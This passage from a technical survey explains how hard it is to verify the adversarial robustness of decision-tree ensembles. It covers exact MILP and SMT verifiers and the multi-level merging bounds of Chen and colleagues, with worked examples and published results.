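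Each of these stumps uses a different feature, so their thresholds can't conflict as they did in the 3-SAT construction. The difficulty comes entirely from having to divide one budget among the features. In the L-infinity norm, the same three stumps are trivial to check because an attacker with a radius of 10 can flip them all at once. Calzavara and colleagues used this to show that keeping thresholds on the same feature well apart, as in large-spread ensembles, does not remove the hardness in L1.

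Their paper extends the proof to L2 and L0, but neither extension works as printed. For L2, the numbers {3, 4} with target 5 produce an ensemble that an attacker can fool, even though no subset adds up to 5. The L2 conclusion still holds, because the knapsack stumps of Wang and colleagues also use separate features. For L0, each number s becomes a tree with s splits. A 30-digit number would need about 10³⁰ splits, so the translation does not take polynomial time. The 3-SAT construction still proves that general ensembles are hard to verify in L0.

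Knapsack is NP-complete, but it is hard only when the numbers are large or very precise. In units of 0.25, the three flips in the example require 11, 19 and 31 units, and the budget G = 11 is 44 units. A program can take the stumps one at a time and record the best score for each number of units used. With 30 stumps and a budget of 1,000 units, the record has about 30,000 entries, while there are about a billion possible selections of stumps to flip.

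Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a sound but incomplete verifier. It divides the radius into steps and rounds in the attacker's favour. Finer steps let it verify more of the robust inputs but take longer. So although verifying stumps in L1 and L2 is hard in theory, a usable approximation exists.

### A fixed number of trees

In the 3-SAT construction, the number of trees, K, grows with the size of the formula. If K is fixed, the n^K limit is polynomial in n, but it can still be impractically large. The next table assumes 64 leaves per tree and a computer that checks a billion combinations per second.

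| Trees (K) | Combinations (64^K) | Time | Increase if n doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 262,144 | under 1 millisecond | 8 times |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1 second | 32 times |
| 8 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3 days | 256 times |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years | 1,024 times |

Parameterized complexity studies which quantities must stay small for a problem to be manageable. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in K if some algorithm solves it in a running time where the exponent on n does not depend on K. The W[1]-hardness result described earlier makes such an algorithm unlikely for verification.

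Verification becomes tractable if the trees are small as well as few. Bassan and colleagues note that with a constant number of leaves per tree, the number of leaf combinations, n^K, depends only on K. For the four-leaf trees of the 3-SAT construction, 15 trees give about a billion combinations, regardless of the number of features. In the 2024 version of their paper, Ordyniak and colleagues proved the stronger result that the trees can be large if each has only a few leaves of its rarer label, as in a fraud-detection tree with 500 "legitimate" leaves and three "fraud" leaves. Their proof translates the ensemble into a logical circuit and applies a general theorem about circuits of limited complexity. For ten trees with three rare leaves each, the bound on that complexity is 3 × 2³⁰, so the theorem establishes the problem's complexity class but does not provide a practical verifier.

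The problem remains NP-hard if only the size of the trees is small, as the 3-SAT construction shows. Requiring each tree to test its features in a fixed order does not help either. In their 2025 extended version, Ordyniak and colleagues found that such ordered trees behave like ordinary ones for every problem and parameter they studied.

The number of features the attacker may change can also stay small. If the features are yes/no, a verifier can try every set of up to k features and run the model on each changed input, without looking inside the trees. Ordyniak and colleagues use this to show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for fixed k, for any model that predicts in polynomial time. With 784 features, there are about 80 million ways to change exactly three and 2.4 trillion ways to change exactly five. They also show that the problem is W[1]-hard in k even when every tree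 has constant size, so the exponent of the input size in the running time probably has to depend on k.

Fixing the number of weak learners makes verification easier only because the weak learners are trees. For linear models, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off, Bassan and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change is NP-complete even with two models. Two linear models are again enough to encode subset-sum, since one can test whether the selected numbers add up to at least G and the other whether they add up to at most G. Both conditions hold only if the sum is exactly G. A tree's leaf boxes cannot encode a weighted sum as compactly.

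### Robustness results and explanation results

Both groups studied how hard it is to explain a prediction, and only some of their results concern robustness. The table lists the five problems that Bassan and colleagues studied, for yes/no features. #P is a class of counting problems, and Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems believed to be harder than NP. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

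| Problem | One tree | Ensemble of trees | Relation to robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest number of features whose change alters the prediction | polynomial | NP-complete | r* in the L0 norm |
| Check whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason | polynomial | coNP-complete | robustness when the attacker controls all other features |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | explanation only |
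| Count the settings of the other features that keep the prediction | polynomial | #P-complete | a proportion, with no guarantee for every input |
| Compute a feature's Shapley value, its share of the credit for the prediction | polynomial | #P-hard | explanation only |

The first two rows also apply to verification. The question from the 3-SAT proof is a special case of the second row, in which the given set is empty and the attacker may change everything. Bassan and colleagues determined exactly how hard the second row's problem is by translating it into the search for a clique of K compatible leaves, the graph problem from the previous section. For a fixed number of trees, it is therefore no harder than clique search, for which fast heuristics exist.

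Finding the smallest sufficient reason (third row) is NP-hard even for a single tree, whose robustness a verifier can establish in linear time. An ensemble that is "hard to interpret" in this sense is therefore not necessarily hard to verify. Most of these proofs also assume yes/no features, for which an L-infinity ball contains either the original input alone or every possible input. Bassan and colleagues state that their results extend to numerical features, but the problems in the table do not include a small L-infinity ball around a numerical input, which is the case most tree verifiers address.

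### Hard constructions and trained models

These proofs construct ensembles from logical formulas and lists of numbers, and a learning algorithm may not produce anything like them. NP-completeness implies that, unless P = NP, any exact verifier will be slow on some ensembles. We can't infer from this how common those ensembles are, or whether an ensemble of 500 trees trained on loan data is one of them.

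The constructions also depend on scores that exactly equal the cut-off. In the 3-SAT ensemble, a single tree that outputs 0 changes the result. A trained model often has enough margin for a crude calculation to show that an input is robust. One such calculation extends the tree-by-tree check from majority votes to scores by adding up the worst output each tree can produce within the ball. If the total still has the right sign, the input is robust. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the ensemble, but it ignores whether any single input could produce all of those worst outputs at once.

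In 2019, Andriushchenko and Hein compared this bound with exact results from a solver, on boosted trees of depth 4 in the L-infinity norm. The values below are percentages of test inputs that the model misclassifies or whose prediction an attacker can change. The values for the bound also include robust inputs that the calculation could not prove robust. The robustly trained models come from Andriushchenko and Hein's method, which minimises the same kind of bound during training.

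| Dataset | Radius | Standard, exact | Standard, bound | Robustly trained, exact | Robustly trained, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 55.2 | 61.7 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| RNA sequences | 0.025 | 37.6 | 47.1 | 21.3 | 21.4 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 89.6 | 100 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Across the eight datasets compared, conflicts between trees mattered for up to about 10% of inputs with standard models and at most 0.5% with robustly trained ones. The lower figure for robust models might simply reflect their training, which optimised the bound. But Andriushchenko and Hein also trained models on successful attacks, without using the bound, and for those the gap was at most 0.8 percentage points.

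## Exact verification with integer programming and logic solvers

Adding up each tree's worst output is quick, but it can fail to prove that a robust input is robust. To settle every case, a verifier can translate the ensemble into a standard problem and pass it to a general-purpose solver. Kantchelian and colleagues did this in 2015 with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

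### Two trees as an integer program

Trees A and C of the toy spam filter give the message at (0.60, 0.50) scores of 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1.0, so the prediction is spam. The program has one variable for each threshold and one for each leaf.

| Variable | Equals 1 when | Score of the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | x₁ ≤ 0.30 | |
| p₂ | x₁ ≤ 0.50 | |
| q | x₂ ≤ 0.70 | |
| a₁ | tree A: x₁ ≤ 0.50 and x₂ ≤ 0.70 | −0.6 |
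| a₂ | tree A: x₁ ≤ 0.50 and x₂ > 0.70 | +0.4 |
| a₃ | tree A: x₁ > 0.50 | +0.8 |
| c₁ | tree C: x₁ ≤ 0.30 | −0.4 |
| c₂ | tree C: x₁ > 0.30 | +0.2 |

The threshold variables must be 0 or 1, and the leaf variables can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the L-infinity norm there is one more variable, b, which stands for the size of the change. The solver minimises b under these constraints:

| Constraint | Purpose |
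|---|---|
| p₁ ≤ p₂ | a value of at most 0.30 is also at most 0.50 |
| a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1 and c₁ + c₂ = 1 | one leaf per tree |
| a₁ + a₂ = p₂ = 1 − a₃ | first split of tree A |
| a₁ ≤ q ≤ 1 − a₂ | second split of tree A |
| c₁ = p₁ = 1 − c₂ | the split of tree C |
| −0.6a₁ + 0.4a₂ + 0.8a₃ − 0.4c₁ + 0.2c₂ ≤ 0 | the prediction changes |
| 0.10p₂ + 0.20p₁ ≤ b | change to x₁ |
| 0.20(1 − q) ≤ b | change to x₂ |

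The constraint p₁ ≤ p₂ keeps the two trees consistent. Without it, the solver could send the same message down the x₁ > 0.50 branch in tree A and the x₁ ≤ 0.30 branch in tree C. The first split of tree A uses equalities, but the second uses inequalities because messages with x₁ > 0.50 never reach it, and for those messages q can be either 0 or 1.

Once the threshold variables are whole numbers, the leaf variables are too. For example, if p₂ and q are both 1, the constraints force a₃ and a₂ to 0, which leaves a₁ = 1. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore declared the leaf variables as continuous, so that the solver has fewer integer variables to search over.

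The last two constraints work because the smallest change to a feature depends only on which thresholds it crosses. The message's x₁ can stay above 0.50 with no change, fall to 0.50 with a change of 0.10, or fall to 0.30 with a change of 0.30, and 0.10p₂ + 0.20p₁ takes exactly these three values. For the L1 norm, the solver minimises 0.10p₂ + 0.20p₁ + 0.20(1 − q) and needs no b. For L2 it minimises the squared length of the change, 0.01p₂ + 0.08p₁ + 0.04(1 − q), and for L0 the number of changed features, p₂ + (1 − q). Everything else stays the same.

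The solution is p₂ = q = 1 and p₁ = 0. It selects the leaves a₁ and c₂, which give a score of −0.4, and it has b = 0.10, which is r* for the two trees. To answer the yes-or-no question for a given ε, a verifier can instead require b ≤ ε and look for any solution.

An integer program can also include facts about the data. For example, three yes/no features might record a message's language, with exactly one of them equal to 1. If the variable sᵢ is 1 when feature i is 0, and 0 otherwise, the constraint s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 2 rules out a message in more than one language or in none.

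### How the program grows with the number of trees

The two-tree program has three threshold variables, five leaf variables, b, and twelve constraints (a line with two equalities or inequalities counts as two). A program for K trees with n leaves each has at most K(n − 1) threshold variables, Kn leaf variables, and K(3n − 2) + 1 constraints. The table assumes 64 leaves per tree.

| Trees (K) | Threshold variables, at most | Leaf variables | Constraints, at most | Leaf combinations |
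|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 630 | 640 | 1,901 | 10¹⁸ |
| 100 | 6,300 | 6,400 | 19,001 | 10¹⁸⁰ |
| 1,000 | 63,000 | 64,000 | 190,001 | 10¹⁸⁰⁶ |

Kantchelian and colleagues used one variable for each distinct test, even when it occurs in several trees. An ensemble with 784 yes/no features therefore needs at most 784 threshold variables, however many trees it has. The integer program is small enough to write down even for a thousand trees, but it may still take a long time to solve because integer programming is NP-hard.

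### Branch and bound

MILP solvers use branch and bound. They start by solving the linear relaxation, which is the same program without the whole-number requirement and is quick to solve. Every actual attack also satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the relaxed minimum can't be larger than r*.

In the two-tree example, the relaxed solution has p₂ = a₁ = 0.71 and a₃ = 0.29. This puts 71% of the message in one leaf of tree A and 29% in another, which brings the total score to exactly 0 with b = 0.071. A real message reaches only one leaf of each tree, so the solution is not an attack, but it proves r* is at least 0.071.

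The solver then branches on a fractional variable, here p₂. With p₂ = 0, tree A must output +0.8 and tree C +0.2, so the prediction can't change and this branch has no solution. With p₂ = 1, the relaxed minimum is b = 0.10 and every variable is a whole number. No branches remain, so r* is 0.10.

With a larger ensemble, most branches still have fractional solutions, so the solver has to branch again. It can drop a branch if the relaxation there has no solution or has a minimum no better than the best attack found so far. If the user stops the search early, the best attack gives an upper bound on r* and the smallest relaxed minimum among the open branches gives a lower bound.

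Starting the solver from a good attack lets it drop more branches. Kantchelian and colleagues did this for the digit model they had retrained on altered images, finding the attack with a fast heuristic that repeatedly changes whichever single feature moves the score furthest. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that MILP took about ten minutes per image on another robustly trained digit model, with 200 trees, compared with 12.6 seconds for their own lower-bound method.

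### Fractional leaves in many trees

The number of branches depends on how close the relaxed minimum is to the true one. *Tightness of prescriptive tree-based mixed-integer optimization formulations* (Biggs and Perakis, 2023) showed that the relaxation can be inexact even for one tree. In its example, the tree tests whether w ≤ 5 and, if so, whether w ≤ 2. A relaxed solution can put half its weight on the leaf for 2 < w ≤ 5, half on the leaf for w > 5 and none on the leaf for w ≤ 2, yet give the variable for "w ≤ 2" the value 0.5. The paper gives this example for a closely related encoding by Mišić, but the same values satisfy the constraints of Kantchelian and colleagues.

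Because of this discrepancy, adding a second tree can give the relaxation a total that no input produces. Suppose the tree outputs +1 if w ≤ 2 and −1 otherwise, and a stump outputs −1 if w ≤ 2 and +1 otherwise. The total is 0 for every input. In the relaxed solution, the tree outputs −1, while the stump is split evenly between its two leaves and outputs 0, so the total is −1.

With many trees, these errors add up. Suppose an ensemble has ten binary features and one tree for each of the 45 pairs of features. Each tree outputs −1 if its two features differ and +1 if they are equal. At most 25 pairs can differ, when five features are 0 and five are 1, so the lowest total is 20 − 25 = −5. In the relaxation, every threshold variable can be 0.5. Each tree then puts half its weight on each of its two −1 leaves, and the total is −45, the same bound as adding up each tree's lowest output separately.

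If the cut-off is −10, this ensemble is robust to every possible change, but the solver needs many branches to prove it. After the solver fixes four of the features, two at 0 and two at 1, the relaxed total can still be −17.

A tighter encoding can reduce the branching. *Optimization of Tree Ensembles (2017)*, which introduced Mišić's encoding for finding the input with the best predicted outcome, reports that it gives tighter bounds than a standard alternative and solves small to medium-sized problems within minutes. Biggs and Perakis started from a classical encoding that has a separate copy of the features for each leaf, and derived one that does not need the copies. For a single tree, all the corner points of its relaxation have whole-number leaf variables, so no branching is needed. This is not generally true for ensembles. In the 45-tree example, the encoding would still allow −45,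 since each tree can mix the points (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose average is (0.5, 0.5) for every pair.

Another of their encodings is exact for any number of trees if all the splits are on one feature. In simulations, the encoding that is exact for a single tree sometimes cut solving times considerably for ensembles with few trees. The encoding designed for repeated splits gave much tighter bounds when there were few features, but generally did not speed up the exact search.

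### Verification as a logical formula

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula that contains, for instance, arithmetic conditions can be true. Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, used it in a tool called VeriGB. For trees A and C, with scores s_A and s_C, the formula joins four parts with "and":

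- (x₁ ≤ 0.50 and x₂ ≤ 0.70 and s_A = −0.6) or (x₁ ≤ 0.50 and x₂ > 0.70 and s_A = 0.4) or (x₁ > 0.50 and s_A = 0.8)
- (x₁ ≤ 0.30 and s_C = −0.4) or (x₁ > 0.30 and s_C = 0.2)
- s_A + s_C ≤ 0
- |x₁ − 0.60| ≤ ε and |x₂ − 0.50| ≤ ε

Any values that make the formula true are a successful attack. If the solver proves that none exist, the message is robust at radius ε. The formula has no objective to minimise, so finding r* requires a binary search over ε.

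VeriGB first removes the leaves that no input in the ball can reach. At ε = 0.15, only two leaves remain in tree A and one in tree C. For models with several classes, it checks each rival class separately so the checks can run in parallel.

Einziger and colleagues used the SMT solver Z3 to test boosted models on handwritten digits, running it on a 36-core machine with a limit of ten minutes per input. The table shows results for 200 training images when each pixel can change by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. The robust share includes misclassified images whose predicted label can't change.

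| Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Proved robust | Attack found | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 87.9% | 16.5% | 83.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 100 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 97.0% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 50 | 96.7% | 53% | 38.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

At depth 10, increasing the number of trees from 50 to 100 cut the share of images proved robust from 53% to 15%. The share with a successful attack also fell, so the drop in proofs is not evidence that the larger model is less robust. The larger model's true robustness could be anywhere from 15% to 75%.

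Einziger and colleagues also compared models of similar accuracy. With 100 trees of depth 4, Z3 proved 53% of the images robust and timed out on 3%. With 20 trees of depth 10, it proved 39.5% robust and never timed out. The model with many shallow trees was more robust but slightly harder to verify, though Z3 timed out on only six images.

Whether the solver finishes in time depends on the data as well as the model's size. For traffic-sign models with 3,072 features and 43 classes, the solver timed out on only 1% of the images, even with large models.

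### Finding every input that breaks a rule

*Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (Sato, Kuruma and colleagues, 2019) uses Z3 to check rules over a model's whole input range, such as "a house with a living area of at least 7,000 square feet costs at least $500,000". If the solver finds a house for which the model's prediction breaks the rule, the method builds a box around it and extends the box in steps until the solver finds no violations in the added strip. It then cuts off parts of the box that the solver proves free of violations and repeats the search outside the box. The final boxes contain every violation and some harmless inputs, and a developer can use them to filter inputs before they reach the model.

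For a boosted model with 100 trees of depth 3 and seven features, checking the living-area rule took 822 solver calls and about 18 minutes. Cutting reduced the boxes to 74% of their original volume. A second rule, that no predicted price reaches $10 million, held for every input, so one call was enough. The times for that single call show how the solver scales to larger models.

| Trees (depth 3) | Time | Depth (100 trees) | Time |
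|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 seconds | 3 | 0.9 seconds |
| 160 | 2 seconds | 5 | 15 seconds |
| 200 | 11 minutes | 8 | 11 minutes |
| 250 | 1.9 hours | 10 | 1.3 hours |
| 300 | 14 hours | 12 | 4.2 hours |
| 320 | 20 hours | 14 | 15 hours |
| 330 | over 24 hours | 15 | over 24 hours |

The time grew about 300-fold between 160 and 200 trees. This may be because, with fewer trees, even the sum of the trees' highest leaf values stays below $10 million, whereas with more trees the solver has to work out which leaves can occur together. Sato and colleagues did not test this explanation. They considered their full method practical for up to about 200 trees of depth 4 or less.

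Einziger and colleagues got further on the same house-price data with the same solver. With models of up to 500 trees, they checked whether changing six area measurements by up to 160 square feet could move the predicted price by more than $100,000. Under a ten-minute limit, no inputs timed out below 500 trees, and only 16% did at 500. Their machine had more cores, but they probably got further mainly because they checked small changes to individual inputs, which rule out most leaves, while a rule about all houses does not.

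Newer work has reached larger models with similar encodings. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) searches the whole input space for glitches, where a small, steady increase in one feature makes the prediction flip and then flip back. It builds on the encoding of Kantchelian and colleagues and adds an SMT version. For most models, with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 and hundreds of features, the tool finished within a limit of about an hour and a half. But it found glitches in almost every model, and finding one can be much faster than proving that none exists, so the result doesn't show that a robustness proof would be feasible at that size.

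Encodings that select one leaf per tree are also standard outside verification. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees (2025)* uses one with an integer variable for each leaf to include trained forests and boosted models in larger optimisation problems.

### Verification time and training method

In 2025, Gerlach and colleagues measured how an ensemble's training affects the time needed to verify it. They solved the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues with SCIP, an open-source solver, on a single processor core.

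They first tested ordinary random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9. Verification time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both the depth and the number of trees. Forests with ten times as many trees took from ten to more than a thousand times as long to verify.

They then compared eight training methods on six datasets, which ranged from 178 wine samples to 10,000-row samples of malware, fraud and census data. They tuned each method's settings for accuracy and robustness and repeated the experiment seven times. Two methods could not finish on the three largest datasets within 48 hours.

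| Training method | Type | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | boosted | among the fastest |
| Robust Trees (splits chosen with an attacker in mind) | boosted | among the fastest |
| Robust Boost (the method of Andriushchenko and Hein) | boosted | slowest of the boosted models, but often faster than most forests |
| Treant (splits chosen by repeatedly minimising the loss under attack) | forest | similar to Robust Boost |
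| Ordinary random forest | forest | about 10 times that of ordinary boosting |
| Groot (fast splitting rule that allows for an attacker) | forest | about 10 times that of ordinary boosting |
| Robust random forest (a similar fast rule) | forest | about 10 times that of ordinary boosting |
| Noisy forest (noise added to the training data) | forest | variable, often the slowest |

Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. On any one dataset, the slowest method took about 100 times as long as the fastest.

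Groot and robust random forests combined high robustness with short training times, but took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. Robust Boost, by contrast, took about ten times longer to train than to verify. A developer who tunes a model for robustness has to verify every candidate, so a method that trains quickly can still be slow overall.

Boosted ensembles thus seemed easier to verify than random forests, but the comparison doesn't show that boosting is the reason. Tuning gave the methods different tree depths and numbers of trees, and Gerlach and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of size from that of how each method chooses its splits. They believe size alone can't explain the difference, but they did not compare boosted models and forests of equal size. Forests often use much deeper trees, as in the digit experiments of Kantchelian and colleagues.

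Robustness may also affect verification time. Models trained with ordinary boosting and Robust Trees were the fastest to verify but were less robust. The solver can stop on a vulnerable input as soon as it finds an attack within the radius, but it has to rule out every branch on a robust input.

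## Bounds from merging a few trees at a time

In 2019, Chen and colleagues described an algorithm that lies between exact solvers and the quick sum of each tree's worst output. It finds exactly which leaves can occur together within small groups of trees but ignores conflicts between the groups. This gives a lower bound on r*. Larger groups tighten the bound but take longer to process.

### Leaves as nodes of a graph

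The algorithm works on the graph described earlier, in which edges join leaves with overlapping boxes. For a given input and radius, the graph only has to include the leaves whose boxes meet the perturbation ball. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so each clique of K nodes contains one leaf from every tree, and these cliques are the valid leaf combinations. If the model labels the input positive, the verifier has to decide whether any of these cliques has a total score of zero or less.

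Any algorithm that lists cliques can solve this problem, but a general-purpose one may be very slow. The standard Bron–Kerbosch algorithm takes O(3^(m/3)) time in the worst case on a graph with m nodes. For 200 reachable leaves, that is about 6 × 10³¹ steps.

Chen and colleagues use the boxes to simplify the search. Their procedure compares every reachable leaf of the first tree with every reachable leaf of the second. It replaces each overlapping pair with a single node that represents the box the two leaves share and stores the sum of their scores. It then compares these nodes with the leaves of the third tree, and so on. Each new leaf only has to be compared with the shared box, not with every leaf already in the clique. After the last tree, every remaining node represents a valid leaf combination, and the lowest score among them gives the exact answer. With tens or hundreds of trees,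 though, the list of nodes usually becomes too long to store.

### Why the sum of worst leaves gets looser

Let Vₖ be the reachable leaves of tree k, sᵢ the score of leaf i, and v* the lowest total of any valid combination. The sum of worst outputs is then a lower bound on v*:

min of sᵢ over V₁ + … + min of sᵢ over V_K ≤ v*.

This is equivalent to drawing an edge in the graph between every pair of leaves from different trees. The extra edges can create false combinations but can't remove real ones, so the sum is never higher than v*.

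The error can grow with every tree. Suppose an ensemble has two trees, A and B, for each feature. Tree A outputs −0.1 if the feature is at most 0.45 and +0.2 otherwise. Tree B outputs −0.1 if the feature is above 0.55 and +0.2 otherwise. Every feature of the input equals 0.50, and ε is 0.10. An attacker can make either tree of a pair output −0.1, but not both.

| Features | Trees | Score at the input | Lowest score within reach | Sum of worst leaves |
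|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| 100 | 200 | 40 | 10 | −20 |

The ensemble is robust at every size, but the sum never proves this. Each additional pair of trees increases the error by 0.3. The feature-by-feature method would give the exact answer here because these trees are stumps, but deeper trees can conflict in the same way. In a trained boosted model, later trees often make smaller corrections, so the error may grow more slowly than in this example.

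### Following a path through the trees

Chen and colleagues also gave a tighter bound, computed by checking for overlaps between neighbouring trees. In the example below, four trees score a message at (0.50, 0.50), and ε is 0.10, so each feature can range from 0.40 to 0.60. The verifier starts by discarding the trees' leaves outside the ball.

| Leaf | Condition within the ball | Score |
|---|---|---|
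| 1a | x₁ ≤ 0.45 | −0.2 |
| 1b | x₁ > 0.45 | +0.3 |
| 2a | x₁ ≤ 0.55 | +0.3 |
| 2b | x₁ > 0.55 and x₂ ≤ 0.50 | −0.3 |
| 2c | x₁ > 0.55 and x₂ > 0.50 | +0.2 |
| 3a | x₂ ≤ 0.55 | +0.3 |
| 3b | x₂ > 0.55 | −0.1 |
| 4a | x₁ ≤ 0.52 | +0.3 |
| 4b | x₁ > 0.52 | −0.1 |

The message reaches leaves 1b, 2a, 3a and 4a, which give it a score of 1.2. The worst leaves are 1a, 2b, 3b and 4b, and their scores add up to −0.7, so the simple sum doesn't prove robustness.

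The path bound goes through the trees in order. For each leaf i it stores D(i), the lowest total of any path that ends there:

D(i) = sᵢ + min D(j), taken over the leaves j of the previous tree that overlap leaf i.

For each leaf in tree 1, D is the leaf's score. Leaf 2a overlaps both leaves of tree 1, so D(2a) = 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Leaves 2b and 2c overlap only leaf 1b, so D(2b) = 0 and D(2c) = 0.5. In the third tree, D(3a) is 0.3. Leaf 3b can't follow 2b because their x₂ ranges don't overlap, so its best predecessor is 2a and D(3b) = 0. In the last tree, D(4a) is 0.3 and D(4b) is −0.1.

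The path bound is therefore −0.1, much closer to zero than −0.7 but still not a proof. It comes from the path through leaves 1a, 2a, 3b and 4b. Each leaf overlaps the next, but 1a requires x₁ to be at most 0.45 and 4b requires it to be above 0.52. The calculation misses this conflict because trees 1 and 4 are not neighbours.

### Merging in levels

The multi-level algorithm has two settings, the number of trees in a group, T, and the number of levels, L. It works as follows:

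1. Discard every leaf that no input in the ball can reach.
2. Divide the trees, in the order the model lists them, into groups of T.
3. In each group, find all cliques of T leaves. Replace each clique with its shared box, and add up its scores.
4. Treat each group as a single tree whose leaves are these boxes. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until L levels are complete.
5. Compute the sum bound or the path bound for the merged trees.

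With T = 2, the first level of the example merges trees 1 and 2, and trees 3 and 4.

| Merged box | Leaves | Condition within the ball | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1a, 2a | x₁ ≤ 0.45 | 0.1 |
| P2 | 1b, 2a | 0.45 < x₁ ≤ 0.55 | 0.6 |
| P3 | 1b, 2b | x₁ > 0.55 and x₂ ≤ 0.50 | 0 |
| P4 | 1b, 2c | x₁ > 0.55 and x₂ > 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Q1 | 3a, 4a | x₁ ≤ 0.52 and x₂ ≤ 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Q2 | 3a, 4b | x₁ > 0.52 and x₂ ≤ 0.55 | 0.2 |
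| Q3 | 3b, 4a | x₁ ≤ 0.52 and x₂ > 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Q4 | 3b, 4b | x₁ > 0.52 and x₂ > 0.55 | −0.2 |

The lowest scores are now 0 for the first pair of trees and −0.2 for the second, so the sum bound rises from −0.7 to −0.2. This bound is still inconclusive because it combines P3 with Q4, which require different values of x₂.

The second level compares the four P boxes with the four Q boxes. The table gives the total score wherever two boxes overlap.

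| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.7 | none | 0.3 | none |
| P2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| P3 | none | 0.2 | none | none |
| P4 | none | 0.7 | none | 0.3 |

Only nine combinations are possible, and the lowest total is 0.2. All four trees are now in one group, so that total is the exact minimum and the message is robust at radius 0.10.

To bound r*, the verifier repeats the calculation for different radii in a binary search. In this example, the simple sum without merging proves robustness only up to a radius of 0.05, because leaves 2b and 3b become reachable just beyond it. Two levels of merging would raise the bound on r* to at least 0.10.

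The algorithm can stop after any level and still give a sound bound. Each merge removes only combinations that no input can reach, so the bound stays the same or improves. With T = 2, the path bound is always at least as tight as the sum bound one level higher, because it accounts for overlaps between neighbouring pairs as well as within them. In the example, the path bound before any merging was −0.1, while the sum bound after one merge was −0.2.

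The bound also depends on the order of the trees. In the earlier 200-tree example, if trees A and B for each feature are adjacent, one level of merging gives the exact minimum of 10. If all the A trees come before all the B trees, the two trees for a feature are 100 places apart, and the sum bound stays at −20 until a single group contains more than 100 trees.

For a model with several classes, the algorithm compares the correct class with one other class at a time. It pools the trees of the two classes and negates the other class's scores, which turns the comparison into a two-class problem. The smallest resulting bound applies to the whole model.

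### Speed and tightness in the 2019 experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets, using boosted models trained with XGBoost. They measured changes in the L-infinity norm, with features scaled to between 0 and 1, and used the sum bound after merging. The times are averages per input and cover all ten steps of the binary search. The last two columns divide each lower bound by the exact r* from MILP, so 1.00 would mean the bound is exact. The ijcnn1 dataset is a two-class benchmark with 22 features.

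| Dataset (standard models) | Trees | Trees per group | MILP time | Merging time | Merging bound ÷ r* | Linear relaxation ÷ r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 2 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 9 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 4 | 4.64 s | 0.101 s | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Forest cover | 80 | 8 | 355 s | 3.39 s | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Web spam | 100 | 2 | 47.2 s | 0.404 s | 0.66 | 0.26 |
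| Digits 0 to 9 | 200 | 4 | 367 s | 5.14 s | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Clothing images | 200 | 2 | 1,150 s | 11.8 s | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| HIGGS | 300 | 4 | 68 min | 1.29 s | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 23.0 s | 0.585 s | 0.81 | 0.28 |

On HIGGS, merging was about 3,000 times faster than MILP. Merging in groups of four proved an average radius of 0.0022, compared with an exact value of 0.0028. The bound was weakest for web spam, where the average proved radius was 0.66 of r*. The linear relaxation gave much weaker bounds on every dataset and saved little time on the larger models, taking 50 minutes per input on HIGGS.

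The ratios for forest cover, digits 0 to 9, clothing and HIGGS are only approximate, because the two averages in each ratio come from different samples. MILP was so slow on these datasets that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 50 inputs, but they averaged the merging bound over 500. The published speed-up for ijcnn1 is 4.6, although the published times imply about 46, so one of the published figures must be a misprint.

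Chen and colleagues also tested models trained to resist attacks. For the robust 200-tree model of digits 0 to 9, the merging bound averaged 0.253, or 0.96 of the exact value. At a radius of 0.2, the method verified 78% of the test images, while the model's ordinary accuracy was 98%. The bounds were not always tighter for robust models. On forest cover, the ratio of the bound to the exact value was 0.70 for the robust model and 0.79 for the standard one.

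The path bound improved several results, but its running time varied. On the standard HIGGS model, with the same groups of four, it raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.82 and the time from 1.29 to 22.1 seconds. For the robust digit model, the path bound after one level of merging reached 0.264 in 7.74 seconds. This was tighter and faster than the sum bound after two levels, which reached 0.253 in 12.6 seconds.

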